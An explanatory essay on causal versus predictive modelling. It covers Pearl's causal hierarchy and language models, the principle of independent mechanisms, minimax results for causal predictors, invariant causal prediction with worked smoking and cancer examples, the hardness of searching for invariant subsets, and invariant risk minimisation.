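Many decisions do not require estimating a causal effect from data. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two policymakers. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, so he needs only a forecast.

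A little calculus makes the difference precise. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and Π(Y, D) the payoff. The effect of a small change in D on the payoff is

dΠ/dD = ∂Π/∂D + (∂Π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct effect of the decision, and its size depends on Y. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it does not. The second term is the effect that comes through changing Y. This is zero for an umbrella, so the only further information needed is a forecast of Y. A rain dance, however, could help only through this second effect. Even the umbrella decision relies on knowing that umbrellas keep people dry and do not affect the weather, but this causal knowledge does not require a study.

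Admission to hospital is not an umbrella decision, because treatment changes the chance of death. The bail decisions in Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* are a less clear case. A judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home needs to predict what the defendant would do if released. That resembles an ordinary prediction, but court records show this behaviour only for defendants whom judges released, and judges may have released them for reasons missing from the records. The researchers estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime, but they stress that establishing such gains requires "unbiased decision counterfactuals".

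In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they found large benefits at no net cost to the government, which counts against the idea that correlational prediction is useless for policy. They take this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for immediate wider use. Measuring an algorithm's return is still a causal question, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the algorithm.

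### Training data that record interventions

Pearl's argument applies to systems that learn from passive observation, but not all training data are collected that way. A neural network trained on the results of a randomised trial has information about interventions, even if its training method is ordinary curve fitting. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Bareinboim and colleagues place this kind of learning at the level of intervention.

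Pearl gives reinforcement learning slightly less credit, putting it at "level one and three-fourths" in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. A system that has played many games of chess can learn which of two moves more often leads to checkmate. But in his view, without a causal model it can infer nothing about a third move that it has not tried, or about the joint effect of two actions that it has tried only separately. This seems too strong as a description of practice, because systems can sometimes guess the value of an untried action from its similarity to others. Such a guess relies on the assumption that similar actions have similar effects, which fits his point that data alone are not enough.

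Text is a greater difficulty for the original argument. A program that reads that a drug raised mortality in a trial is only observing a sentence, but the sentence reports the result of an intervention. Pearl told Mackenzie that language models had made him reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for training text that already contained causal information. He said the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore" for such data. Three years later, Fokoué still describes language models as provably restricted to the first level. The causal hierarchy theorem does not establish that, because it concerns what can be inferred about mechanisms from recorded values of variables, not from written accounts of those mechanisms.

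Pearl tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT with a puzzle in which two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the other soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl nevertheless held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch to answer a question about inoculation with the same causal structure. This prediction is testable, but it concerned that version of ChatGPT, not the models researchers have tested since.

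*Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces a social media summary of his latest reported statement, from February 2026. In the summary, he argues that language models have mathematical limitations that greater size will not remove. In the summary's example, a hospital collects data on the effects of treatments. Language models receive only what doctors have written about the data, not the raw data, and the doctors already have a mental model of how the disease and the treatment work.

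By Pearl's account of the three levels, this is both an advantage and a limitation. In the drug example, the raw records show 74% survival with the drug and 32% without it, and comparing these figures leads to the wrong policy. A doctor's note that prescribing depends on hypertension supplies the assumption needed to correct the comparison. But a doctor who had only compared the two figures would have written that the drug works, and a model trained only on that conclusion could not check it against the patient records.

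Some researchers want to use language models mainly as a source of such assumptions. Kiciman, a researcher interviewed in a Communications of the ACM article on causal AI, said the models capture a lot of domain knowledge that people can use for causal analysis. In the drug example, a model might propose the graph, and the analyst would then estimate the drug's effect from the patients' records.

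## Why causal relationships can stay stable, and when they do not

A causal graph helps with prediction in a new environment only if some of its relationships still hold there. The usual reason to expect some to hold is that the world consists of separate mechanisms, and a change to one leaves most of the others unchanged. Bühlmann traces the link between causes and stable relationships to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo's work in the 1940s.

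### Independent mechanisms

In Haavelmo's example, someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate formula for its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The formula is good enough for that road, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still apply to the altered car. Haavelmo would say these laws have more autonomy than the formula, because they hold under a wider range of changes to the system. Low autonomy can go unnoticed, since the formula may keep working for years if nothing it depends on changes.

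A regression that uses effects of the target as inputs has the same weakness as the formula. In the smoking example, a change to the equation for cancer can alter the best coefficient for weight loss, even if the equation for weight loss stays the same. If smoking is the only input, its best coefficient depends only on the equation for cancer.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) states the idea in terms of probability distributions. For a cause C and an effect E, the joint distribution is P(C)P(E|C). The paper's principle is that the two factors contain no information about each other, and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Its example is splicing, a step in how cells process genetic information. DNA sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may well be the same, so a model that has learned it from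 one species could be useful for another.

The reverse factorisation, P(E)P(C|E), generally lacks this property because both factors depend on P(C) and P(E|C). In the earlier scan example, the prevalence of the disease, P(C), fell while P(E|C) stayed the same, and both reverse factors changed as a result. The share of people with the finding, P(E), fell from 18% to about 11%, and the chance that a patient with the finding was ill, P(C|E), also fell.

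The principle is an assumption, and Schölkopf and colleagues consider it plausible for natural mechanisms that work the same way whatever their input. It is less plausible where people react to the input. If a hospital starts admitting many more severe cases, its staff may run short of time or become more skilled at treating them. In either case, the new mix of patients would change the relationship between severity and survival.

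### The minimax result

If the target's mechanism does stay the same, there is a precise sense in which the causal predictor is the safest choice. The result has three conditions:

- The data include every causal parent of the target.
- Environments can differ in any mechanism except the target's.
- The changes to the other mechanisms can be arbitrarily large.

Under these conditions, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor. Bühlmann presents this minimax result for linear models with squared error.

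Suppose the target is generated by Y ← f(parents) + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of the parents. The causal predictor f(parents) leaves only the noise as error, so its risk is σ² in every environment. In an environment where interventions have fixed all the other inputs at constant values, those inputs carry no information about Y, so no predictor can have a risk below σ². Every predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least σ², and the causal predictor achieves this minimum. A linear predictor that puts any weight on an effect of the target has a worst-case risk with no upper limit.

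In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a version that does not mention causes. If the distribution of Y given a set of inputs is the same in every environment, including the new one, then predicting from only those inputs gives the lowest worst-case risk over all environments that share this conditional distribution. The causal parents of Y form such a set as long as no intervention acts on Y itself.

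Other sets of predictors may be stable too, such as smoking and weight loss together when environments differ only in how much people smoke. The case for using only causes is therefore strongest when the mechanisms that produce the target's effects are likely to change. When several sets are stable, *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) chooses between them by comparing their estimated worst-case risks.

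Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that modellers can test whether a set of inputs is invariant across the training environments, but not whether it will stay invariant in an environment for which they have no data.

### How large the shift has to be

The third condition, that changes can be arbitrarily large, matters a great deal. To see how much, take the smoking example with more noise in the first two equations, as Arjovsky and colleagues do:

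S ← noise with variance 10

Y ← S + noise with variance 10

W ← Y + noise with variance 1

Least squares on both inputs gives smoking (S) a weight of 1/11 and weight loss (W) a weight of 10/11. If M stands for the noise in weight loss, the error of this all-features predictor is

Y − (1/11)S − (10/11)W = (1/11)(Y − S) − (10/11)M

Y − S has variance 10 and M has variance 1, so the expected squared error is (10 + 100)/121, or about 0.91. The causal predictor, S, has one of 10.

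We can now keep both predictors fixed and change only the equation for weight loss.

| Weight loss in the new environment | Error of all-features predictor | Error of causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| W ← Y + noise with variance 1 (no change) | 0.91 | 10 |
| W ← Y + noise with variance 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| W ← Y + noise with variance 12 | 10 | 10 |
| W ← Y + noise with variance 50 | 41.4 | 10 |
| W ← ½Y + noise with variance 1 | 5.9 | 10 |
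| W ← 0 | 18.3 | 10 |
| W ← 10 | 100.9 | 10 |

If only the variance of the noise in weight loss changes, to v, the all-features predictor has an error of (10 + 100v)/121. The causal predictor is better only when v exceeds 12, twelve times the variance in training. At that point the correlation between weight loss and cancer has fallen from 0.98 to 0.79. Even halving the effect of cancer on weight loss does not make the causal predictor better.

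The threshold depends on how well the causes predict the target. If the first two noise terms have variance σ² instead of 10, the causal predictor has an error of σ², and v must exceed σ² + 2 for that error to be the lower one. When the known causes leave a lot unexplained, as they often do in medicine, the shift may have to be very large before ignoring the effects reduces the error.

The frequency of large shifts also matters if the goal is low average error. Suppose some clinics record a weight loss of 10 for everybody and the rest are like the training environment. The all-features predictor has the higher average error only if more than one in eleven clinics records 10 for everybody.

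Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a related result for a model in which the strength of the link from the target to its effect varies at random between environments. If the strength averages zero, the all-features predictor fitted to the pooled training data never has a lower average error in new environments than the causal predictor, because any link it found in training arose by chance in the few environments it saw. If the average is not zero, they proved that the causal predictor does better only if the strength varies enough. In the smoking example, with an average strength of 1, the standard deviation of the strength would have to exceed about 0.74 for the causal predictor to do better than the fixed all-features predictor. At that threshold, if the strengths followed a normal distribution, cancer would be associated with weight gain in roughly one environment in eleven.

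*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also reports simulations in which causal features give the best accuracy only after a strong shift. Nastl and Hardt accept the minimax theorem but doubt that its assumptions are realistic for data like those in the sixteen prediction tasks they studied. Some methods instead assume a limit on the size of the shift, which lets them keep some of the accuracy gained by using effects of the target as predictors.

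### Causal and anticausal learning

In many prediction problems, none of the inputs is a cause of the target. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal learning, which predicts an effect from its causes, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. They regard recognising handwritten digits as anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7, for example, causes the hand movements that produce the image.

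The minimax result is little help in recognising handwritten digits, where the image is an effect of the digit the writer intended. If the mechanism that turns intentions into images could change arbitrarily, the safest predictor would ignore the image and guess from how common each digit is. Useful anticausal learning therefore has to assume that this mechanism is at least partly stable. If people write their 7s the same way everywhere, but 7s are more common in the new environment, then P(X|Y), the distribution of images given the digit, stays the same and can be reused. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X|Y) first and then using Bayes' rule to obtain P(Y|X). The principle of independent mechanisms therefore does not always justify discarding effects as predictors.

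Researchers can also check one consequence of the principle without any change of environment. Semi-supervised learning tries to improve a predictor by using extra inputs without labels, which provide more information about P(X). In causal learning, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X) if the principle holds, so the extra inputs should not help. In anticausal learning they might help, for example because images of 7s form a cluster that is visible without labels.

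Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with published results from three earlier studies. The clearest evidence came from a study of regression methods on 31 real datasets. Semi-supervised learning reduced the error in all seven datasets that the researchers judged to be anticausal (p = 0.016), but brought no significant improvement in the nine they judged to be causal (p = 0.65). The two classification studies showed the same pattern, but one included only one causal dataset and the other only three. The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, though they sorted the regression data before the analysis. These results modestly support the claim that a cause's distribution contains no information about the mechanism, but they do not test whether the mechanism stays the same in a new environment.

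Researchers disagree about whether ordinary image classification is causal, meaning the image causes the label, or anticausal, meaning the label causes the image. Arjovsky and colleagues present the disagreement as a conversation between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric objects to the anticausal view because the labels in most image datasets come from people who looked at the pictures. He argues that the picture therefore causes the label, and a trained model imitates the annotator. If annotators everywhere label pictures in nearly the same way, P(Y|X) is stable. Irma concludes that this would explain why ERM works so well on such tasks, but she points out that other labels, such as the result of a tumour biopsy, do not come from the image.

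Specifying the label therefore resolves much of the disagreement. Eric is right about datasets with human annotations, but his argument gives less protection than it may seem to. If the whole picture causes the label, the causal predictor and the all-features predictor use the same inputs, and the minimax result gives no reason to remove the grass from a photograph of a cow. Eric accepts that ERM can perform poorly when data are scarce or when the new pictures are unlike the old ones.

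### What breaks the guarantee

Each condition of the minimax result can fail, and some failures favour the all-features predictor. Suppose exposure to asbestos at work also causes lung cancer but is missing from the records. In the training city, its influence is part of the noise in the equation for Y. In a new city, exposure is higher, which raises everybody's cancer score by 5. The causal predictor's error rises from 10 to 35, but the all-features predictor's error rises only from 0.91 to about 1.1. The extra cancer causes extra weight loss, so the all-features predictor captures most of the increase in cancer.

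Changing the target mechanism has a similar result. If a new kind of cigarette halves the effect of smoking on cancer, the causal predictor's error rises to 12.5 and the all-features predictor's to 0.93. Both cases follow from the error formula above. The causal predictor's error is Y − S, and the all-features predictor's error includes only one eleventh of it, so any increase in the squared error is 121 times smaller. This holds as long as cancer still affects weight loss in the same way.

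The causal predictor loses accuracy when the relationship between the target and its recorded causes changes, while the all-features predictor loses accuracy mainly when the relationship between the target and its effects changes. Which change is more likely is a factual question about the hospitals or cities concerned, but the minimax result assumes an answer to it.

Hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both an input and the target, causes a different problem. Let deprivation (D) increase both smoking and, by other routes, cancer:

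D ← noise with variance 5

S ← D + noise with variance 5

Y ← S + D + noise with variance 5

The causal effect of smoking is 1, but least squares on smoking alone gives it a weight of 1.5. People who smoke more also tend to be more deprived, so the weight includes some of the harm that deprivation does. In the training environment, a weight of 1.5 has an error of 7.5, compared with 10 for a weight of 1. In a city where smoking varies as much but is unrelated to deprivation, the error with a weight of 1.5 rises to 12.5, while the error with a weight of 1 remains 10. A model restricted to causes of the target can therefore still be unstable, because ERM may learn the wrong weights for them. According to Bühlmann, some links between causality and invariance still hold under hidden confounding, but only with further assumptions.

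A model can also be too simple to represent a stable mechanism. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the target is the square of its only cause, which is normally distributed around zero with a variance that differs between environments. The only invariant linear rule is to always predict zero, even though the relationship between the cause and the target never changes.

### Causal relationships that hold only locally

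Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that stable causal relationships are common. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright notes that recent work treats invariance under intervention as a hallmark of a correct causal claim. But a claim can pass that test in one place and fail elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt cite her books for the argument that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people assume, and they give class sizes as an example.

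In the late 1980s, Tennessee ran a randomised experiment called Project STAR. It showed that cutting the average class from 23 pupils to 15 could raise test scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations, according to *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) describes how laws on class size became popular with American states after the experiment. California allocated more than $1 billion a year to smaller classes, but Nastl and Hardt report that they seem to have helped much less there. They consider such variation usual. If they are right, a model could correctly learn the effect of class size in Tennessee and still make poor predictions in California, because the mechanism that produces test scores differs between the two states.

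A policy can disappoint without being evidence for this view. After Project STAR, Tennessee's Project Challenge gave the state's poorest districts money to make classes smaller. An evaluation found no evidence that test scores rose in those districts, but it also raised doubts about whether their classes had become smaller. If they had not, the programme did not test the causal relationship between class size and test scores.

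Defenders of the causal approach can reply that a local relationship may be part of a wider one with more parents. Suppose test scores depend on both class size and the teacher's experience. A small experiment can staff its extra classes with experienced teachers, but a state that shrinks all its classes at once may have to hire many beginners. The same equation for test scores could hold in both cases, with a smaller benefit in the state because its teachers would be less experienced. On this account, the full mechanism is stable, and the model with class size alone is missing a parent. A causal graph can also represent differences between places. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a proposal by Pearl and Bareinboim to add a variable that labels the environments. Arrows from this variable mark which mechanisms differ, which determines which conclusions carry over.

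The reply is logically sound, but it makes the principle less useful for prediction. Anyone can blame a failed prediction on a missing parent afterwards, but a modeller has to know and measure the parents beforehand. Haavelmo similarly thought that more basic relationships might lie beneath any given set, and that finding relationships with high autonomy depended on intuition, factual knowledge and fruitful hypotheses rather than analysis. In the case of class sizes, a modeller with data only from Tennessee would have had to guess which features of its schools would differ in California.

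## Invariant causal prediction: testing sets of measured variables

The minimax result assumes that the modeller knows which inputs are the target's causal parents. Data from several environments can help find them. If the parents predict the target in the same way everywhere, a set of variables whose relationship with the target changes between environments cannot be the set of parents. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this reasoning into a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP).

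### The procedure

The modeller needs to know which environment each case came from, but not what differs between the environments. ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the measured variables, including the empty subset, test whether a single linear formula relates that subset to the target in all environments. The errors must also have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of the variables in the subset.
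2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to all the subsets kept.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The faster one fits a regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. The slower one leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression to the rest, and checks whether it predicts the omitted environment as well as it should if the same relationship holds there.

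To apply the steps to the smoking example, suppose that a modeller has data on smoking (S), lung cancer (Y) and weight loss (W), but does not know which of S and W is a cause of cancer. City A follows the original equations, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. In city B, smoking has a variance of 4. City C has wider screening, so W ← ½Y + noise. The table gives the best linear predictor of Y from each subset, followed by its error variance.

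| Inputs | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0; error 2 | 0; error 5 | 0; error 2 |
| Smoking | S; error 1 | S; error 1 | S; error 1 |
| Weight loss | 0.67W; error 0.67 | 0.83W; error 0.83 | 0.67W; error 1.33 |
| Both | 0.5S + 0.5W; error 0.5 | 0.5S + 0.5W; error 0.5 | 0.8S + 0.4W; error 0.8 |

With enough data from cities A and B, two subsets pass: smoking alone, and smoking with weight loss. Smoking is in both, so ICP reports smoking. With cities A and C, smoking alone and the empty subset both pass, the latter because wider screening doesn't change the distribution of cancer. These two subsets share no variables, so ICP reports nothing. With all three cities, smoking alone is the only subset that passes.

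Cities A and C also show why the test has to include the errors. The coefficient on weight loss is 0.67 in both cities, so the change in the relationship can be detected only from the error variance, which doubles.

### The guarantee

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable that ICP reports is a causal parent of the target. The true set of parents satisfies the hypothesis in step 1, so a valid test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. When the test keeps this set, the variables common to all the kept subsets are all parents. Wrongly keeping another subset can only remove variables from the output, so the modeller does not have to correct for the number of subsets tested.

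The guarantee relies on several assumptions. The target's equation must be linear, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment, so no environment may involve an intervention on the target. The noise must be independent of the parents, which generally rules out hidden common causes of the target and its parents. The division into environments also must not depend on the target or its effects, as it would if patients were sorted into environments by how much weight they had lost.

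Peters and colleagues compared ICP with six other methods on simulated data from 100 different settings. ICP kept the rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP was less successful at finding all the parents. It had the best rate of exact recovery in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from noise that is not normally distributed.

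### Why the output is often empty

An empty output satisfies the guarantee, since it contains no false causes. With only one environment, the output is always empty, apart from test errors, because nothing can differ between environments and so the empty subset passes. More environments help only if they differ in the right way. Cities A and C would give an empty output even with unlimited patients, because nothing upstream of cancer differs between them.

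Small samples and weak differences have a similar effect. If the test cannot distinguish an error variance of 2 from one of 5, the empty subset passes for cities A and B as well. Closely related candidates are also a problem. If the number of cigarettes a person smokes and the amount they spend on cigarettes each make the relationship with cancer look stable, each passes alone, and the two subsets have no variable in common.

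Hidden causes can make the target's true parents fail the test. In the earlier example where deprivation affected both smoking and cancer, least squares gave smoking a weight of 1.5, but the weight would be 1.25 in a city where the other influences on smoking have three times the variance. Smoking would therefore fail the test even though it causes cancer, and if no other subset passes, ICP reports no variables. If some subset does pass, Peters and colleagues show that the reported variables are still direct or indirect causes of the target, provided that the tests make no errors and no effects happen to cancel out.

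With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set of causes that ICP finds but never shrink it. For linear models with normal noise, a separate experiment on each variable other than the target is enough to find all of the target's parents, provided that each experiment changes the variable's mean or variance. Differences between hospitals or countries rarely meet these conditions.

### Yeast genes and college degrees

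Biologists can come closer to this ideal by deleting genes. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, and looked for genes whose activity affects that of another gene.

The researchers divided the deletions into three groups so that they could keep some for checking. When they looked for effects of a gene in one group, they used only the deletions in the other two. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene. For each target, they used a regression method to pick ten candidate genes, then used ICP to test subsets of up to three. They counted a reported effect as correct if deleting the cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range.

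ICP found eight effects that could be checked, and six were correct. About 9.2% of all pairs met the same criterion, so eight random guesses would include fewer than one correct effect on average. The other methods each got one or two of their eight strongest candidates right.

This is good evidence that ICP can find real causes, but its precision depends on the settings. The researchers accepted results for a target only if at least one subset fit the data reasonably well. When they loosened that requirement, only 9 of 21 reported effects were correct. Even with the stricter requirement, the significance level implied about a 1% chance of any false report, so two apparent errors in eight suggest that some assumption failed. The check is also imperfect because it relies on a single sample for each deleted gene.

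The method also missed nearly all of the apparent effects. A rate of 9.2% among about nine million pairs means there were more than 800,000, although many would be chance fluctuations or indirect effects. ICP might suit a biologist who wants a few promising genes to study, but it gives someone who wants the best prediction few variables to use. Whether its output is causal is a separate question from how well predictors built from that output do on tabular benchmarks.

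A second application used no experimental data. It covered 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, and the target was whether each pupil earned a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two environments, those who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college and the rest. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test.

ICP also provides a range for each coefficient by combining the confidence intervals from all the subsets that pass. Only two variables had ranges that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both effects are plausible, but the analysis assumes that distance from a college has no direct effect on earning a degree. This is doubtful, since living nearby can make college cheaper to attend.

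### When the target's own noise changes

A direct change to the target's mechanism violates the assumptions and can produce a result worse than an empty output. In the version of the smoking example used here, smoking and the noise in cancer both have variance 10, and the noise in weight loss has variance 1. Suppose the noise in cancer has variance 20 in a second city, perhaps because exposure to asbestos varies more there.

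With smoking as the only predictor, the error variance doubles from 10 to 20, so the true cause fails the test. The empty subset also fails, because the variance of cancer rises from 20 to 30. But with weight loss alone, the coefficient and the error variance both change only from about 0.95 to 0.97. A test with a few hundred patients from each city would usually miss such a small change, and ICP would then report weight loss as a cause of cancer.

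With unlimited data, every subset would fail, and the output would be empty instead of wrong. If the modeller can assume that the target's mechanism changed in at most a few environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any subset that is stable in all but that many. This requires a good number of environments, so it doesn't help with two cities.

### Curved relationships

The linear version can also reject the true parents when their effect on the target is curved. The natural extension tests whether the distribution of the target, given the variables in a subset, is the same in every environment. This is difficult to test without assuming the shape of the relationship, because there may be few cases with similar inputs to compare.

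*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) compares several such tests. The one that performed well across a large variety of simulations resembles the faster linear test. It fits one flexible model to the pooled data, then compares the distribution of the model's errors between environments. The performance of all the tests depended heavily on the true causal structure, and they had trouble detecting causes when the target had more than two parents. This is a serious limitation in medicine or economics, where most outcomes have many causes.

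### The cost of the search

Thirteen variables have 8,192 subsets, and thirty have over a billion. ICP can stop early when the answer is empty, for example once the empty subset passes, but it must test every subset to return a non-empty answer. To reduce the number of tests, researchers can limit the size of the subsets or, as in the yeast study, first choose a short list of candidates. The guarantee then also depends on the limit being large enough to include all the parents, or on the list containing them.

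Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, avoid the search by examining an already trained model. They replace one input's values with values from a reference environment and measure how much the predictions change. If the size of the change differs between environments, they classify the input as spurious. The check assumes that the causes have the same distribution everywhere, so it would wrongly classify smoking as spurious in city B. ICP, by contrast, needs the causes' distribution to vary between environments. If that distribution and the target's mechanism both stay the same, so does the target's distribution, and the empty subset passes.

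Other researchers have looked for estimators that work better with many variables. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two from 2024. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), by Fan, Fang, Gu and Zhang, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for relationships that differ between environments. FAIR, by Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan, extends the idea to nonlinear relationships.

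Unlike ICP, which tends to report too few variables, these estimators tend to keep too many. With unlimited data they keep all the parents, and they drop an effect of the target only if the effect's own mechanism changes between the environments. With cities A and B they would keep both smoking and weight loss, which helps prediction in similar cities, but weight loss is not a cause. To reach a given accuracy, EILLS needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary regression. But this holds only for the exact minimum of its objective, and the time needed to find that minimum grows exponentially with the number of variables. FAIR can use a form of gradient descent that works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum.

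Gu and colleagues proved that the difficulty lies in the problem itself. They considered only two environments, with all variances and covariances known exactly, and asked whether any non-empty subset of the variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve a large class of difficult problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

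The proof turns a logic puzzle into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three statements joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Seven of the eight ways of setting a clause's three statements satisfy it. For each clause, the proof creates one input for each of these seven ways, and it adds one extra input for the whole puzzle. It sets the covariances so that a subset is invariant only if it contains the extra input and one way of satisfying each clause, with no contradictions between them, so finding an invariant subset solves the puzzle.

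The problem stays hard even if there is at most one invariant subset, if the error variances must match as in ICP, or if each input is correlated with only a few others. Getting reliably close to an invariant predictor is also hard, whereas fast approximations predict reasonably well when choosing a few useful inputs for an ordinary regression. But the theorem is about the worst case, and real hospital data may be much easier than data constructed to encode a logic puzzle.

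### Invariance-guided regularisation

Gu and colleagues respond with a method that gives up the full search. It chooses the coefficients β to minimise

½ × average squared error + γ Σ_j w_j |β_j|

where w_j is a penalty weight for input j. To calculate it, the method examines all subsets of at most k inputs that include j and finds the one whose best predictions differ least between environments. The size of that remaining difference is w_j. An input that belongs to some small invariant subset has a weight of zero and incurs no penalty.

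The modeller sets γ. A value of zero gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A large enough value gives the causal predictor, provided that each parent belongs to an invariant subset of at most k inputs and that adding an unstable input to any subset makes the subset's coefficients differ between environments. Values in between give a compromise between the two.

With equal amounts of data from cities A, B and C, least squares gives 0.58S + 0.46W. Only weight loss has a nonzero penalty weight, so raising γ changes the predictor first to 0.79S + 0.23W and then to S alone. The table shows each predictor's expected squared error in city A and in a similar city whose clinics record zero weight loss for everyone.

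| Predictor | City A | Weight not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares: 0.58S + 0.46W | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Compromise: 0.79S + 0.23W | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Causal: S | 1 | 1 |

The compromise removes most of the extra error from missing weights, and in city A it is much more accurate than the causal predictor. But the method compares predictions and does not account for error variances. It would not penalise weight loss if the data came only from cities A and C, because the coefficient is 0.67 in both.

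Gu and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 on the daily returns of two property companies' shares. The inputs were the same day's returns of 99 other large companies and the previous day's returns of all 100. With 199 inputs, the method has to examine 19,900 subsets instead of about 8 × 10⁵⁹. The researchers trained on two blocks of 100 days, chose γ on the next 200 days, and recorded the worst R² from four later blocks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The worst R² averaged 0.13 for one company and 0.05 for the other, compared with 0.05 and −0.01 for the best rival method.

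On climate data, the researchers trained on 1950 and 2000, chose γ on 2010 and tested on 2020. The errors were only about 3% lower than those of the best rival on all four measures, and for air temperature the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Choosing γ on a later period probably helped in both tests, since it let the researchers match the amount of caution to a shift that had already happened. The results support using the method for prediction under moderate change, but they are not evidence that it found the true causes of these share prices, because nobody knows those causes.

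## Invariant risk minimisation: learning from raw inputs

ICP and the methods that followed it choose among variables that someone has already measured and named. A photograph provides only pixel values, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the real-world things photographed, not between pixels.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn a stable feature that is a function of the raw inputs, for cases where no subset of the inputs will do. Suppose that images of handwritten digits are coloured red or green, and the task is to recognise the digit whatever its colour. An image of 14 by 14 pixels has 196 values in a red channel and 196 in a green one. These 392 inputs have about 10¹¹⁸ subsets, which is far too many to test. None of them would work anyway, because a red digit has ink only in the red channel and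 a green digit only in the green one, so any pixel that shows part of the digit also reveals its colour. Adding the two channels together gives the shape without the colour.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The classifier must be optimal in every training environment, which means that no other classifier using the same features would have a lower risk in any of them. Among the pairs that meet this condition, IRM chooses the one with the lowest total training risk:

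minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

where w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. Under squared error and the usual classification losses, the best classifier depends only on the average target among cases with the same features, so the condition requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in every training environment, for any feature value h that occurs in them.

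In the example of cows and camels, a representation that encodes only the background fails, because the background predicts the animal better in one country than in the other. A representation that encodes the animal's shape can pass. One that discards everything can also pass if cows are equally common in both countries, but its risk is high, so it would not be the solution to IRM.

The condition concerns only averages, so the noise in the target may differ between environments. ICP rejected smoking as a cause of cancer when the noise in cancer varied more in one city than in another, but IRM would accept it.

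### From the objective to a gradient penalty

The condition is hard to use in training because checking even one representation requires solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty that grows as w gets further from optimal.

The researchers penalise the slope of each environment's risk with respect to w. A more obvious penalty is the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but gradient descent cannot follow the way that distance changes. Suppose Φ multiplies an unstable feature by a small number c. The best classifier can undo this by dividing its weight by c. As c shrinks, the distance therefore grows without limit, even though Φ is getting closer to dropping the feature, and at c = 0 it suddenly falls to zero. The slope changes smoothly, and for the usual losses it is zero exactly when w is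 optimal.

A second problem is that halving Φ and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the slope. Training could repeat this trick until the penalty almost vanished, without making the predictor any more invariant. The solution is to fix w. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is enough to let w be the single number 1, so that Φ becomes the whole predictor. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

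minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ

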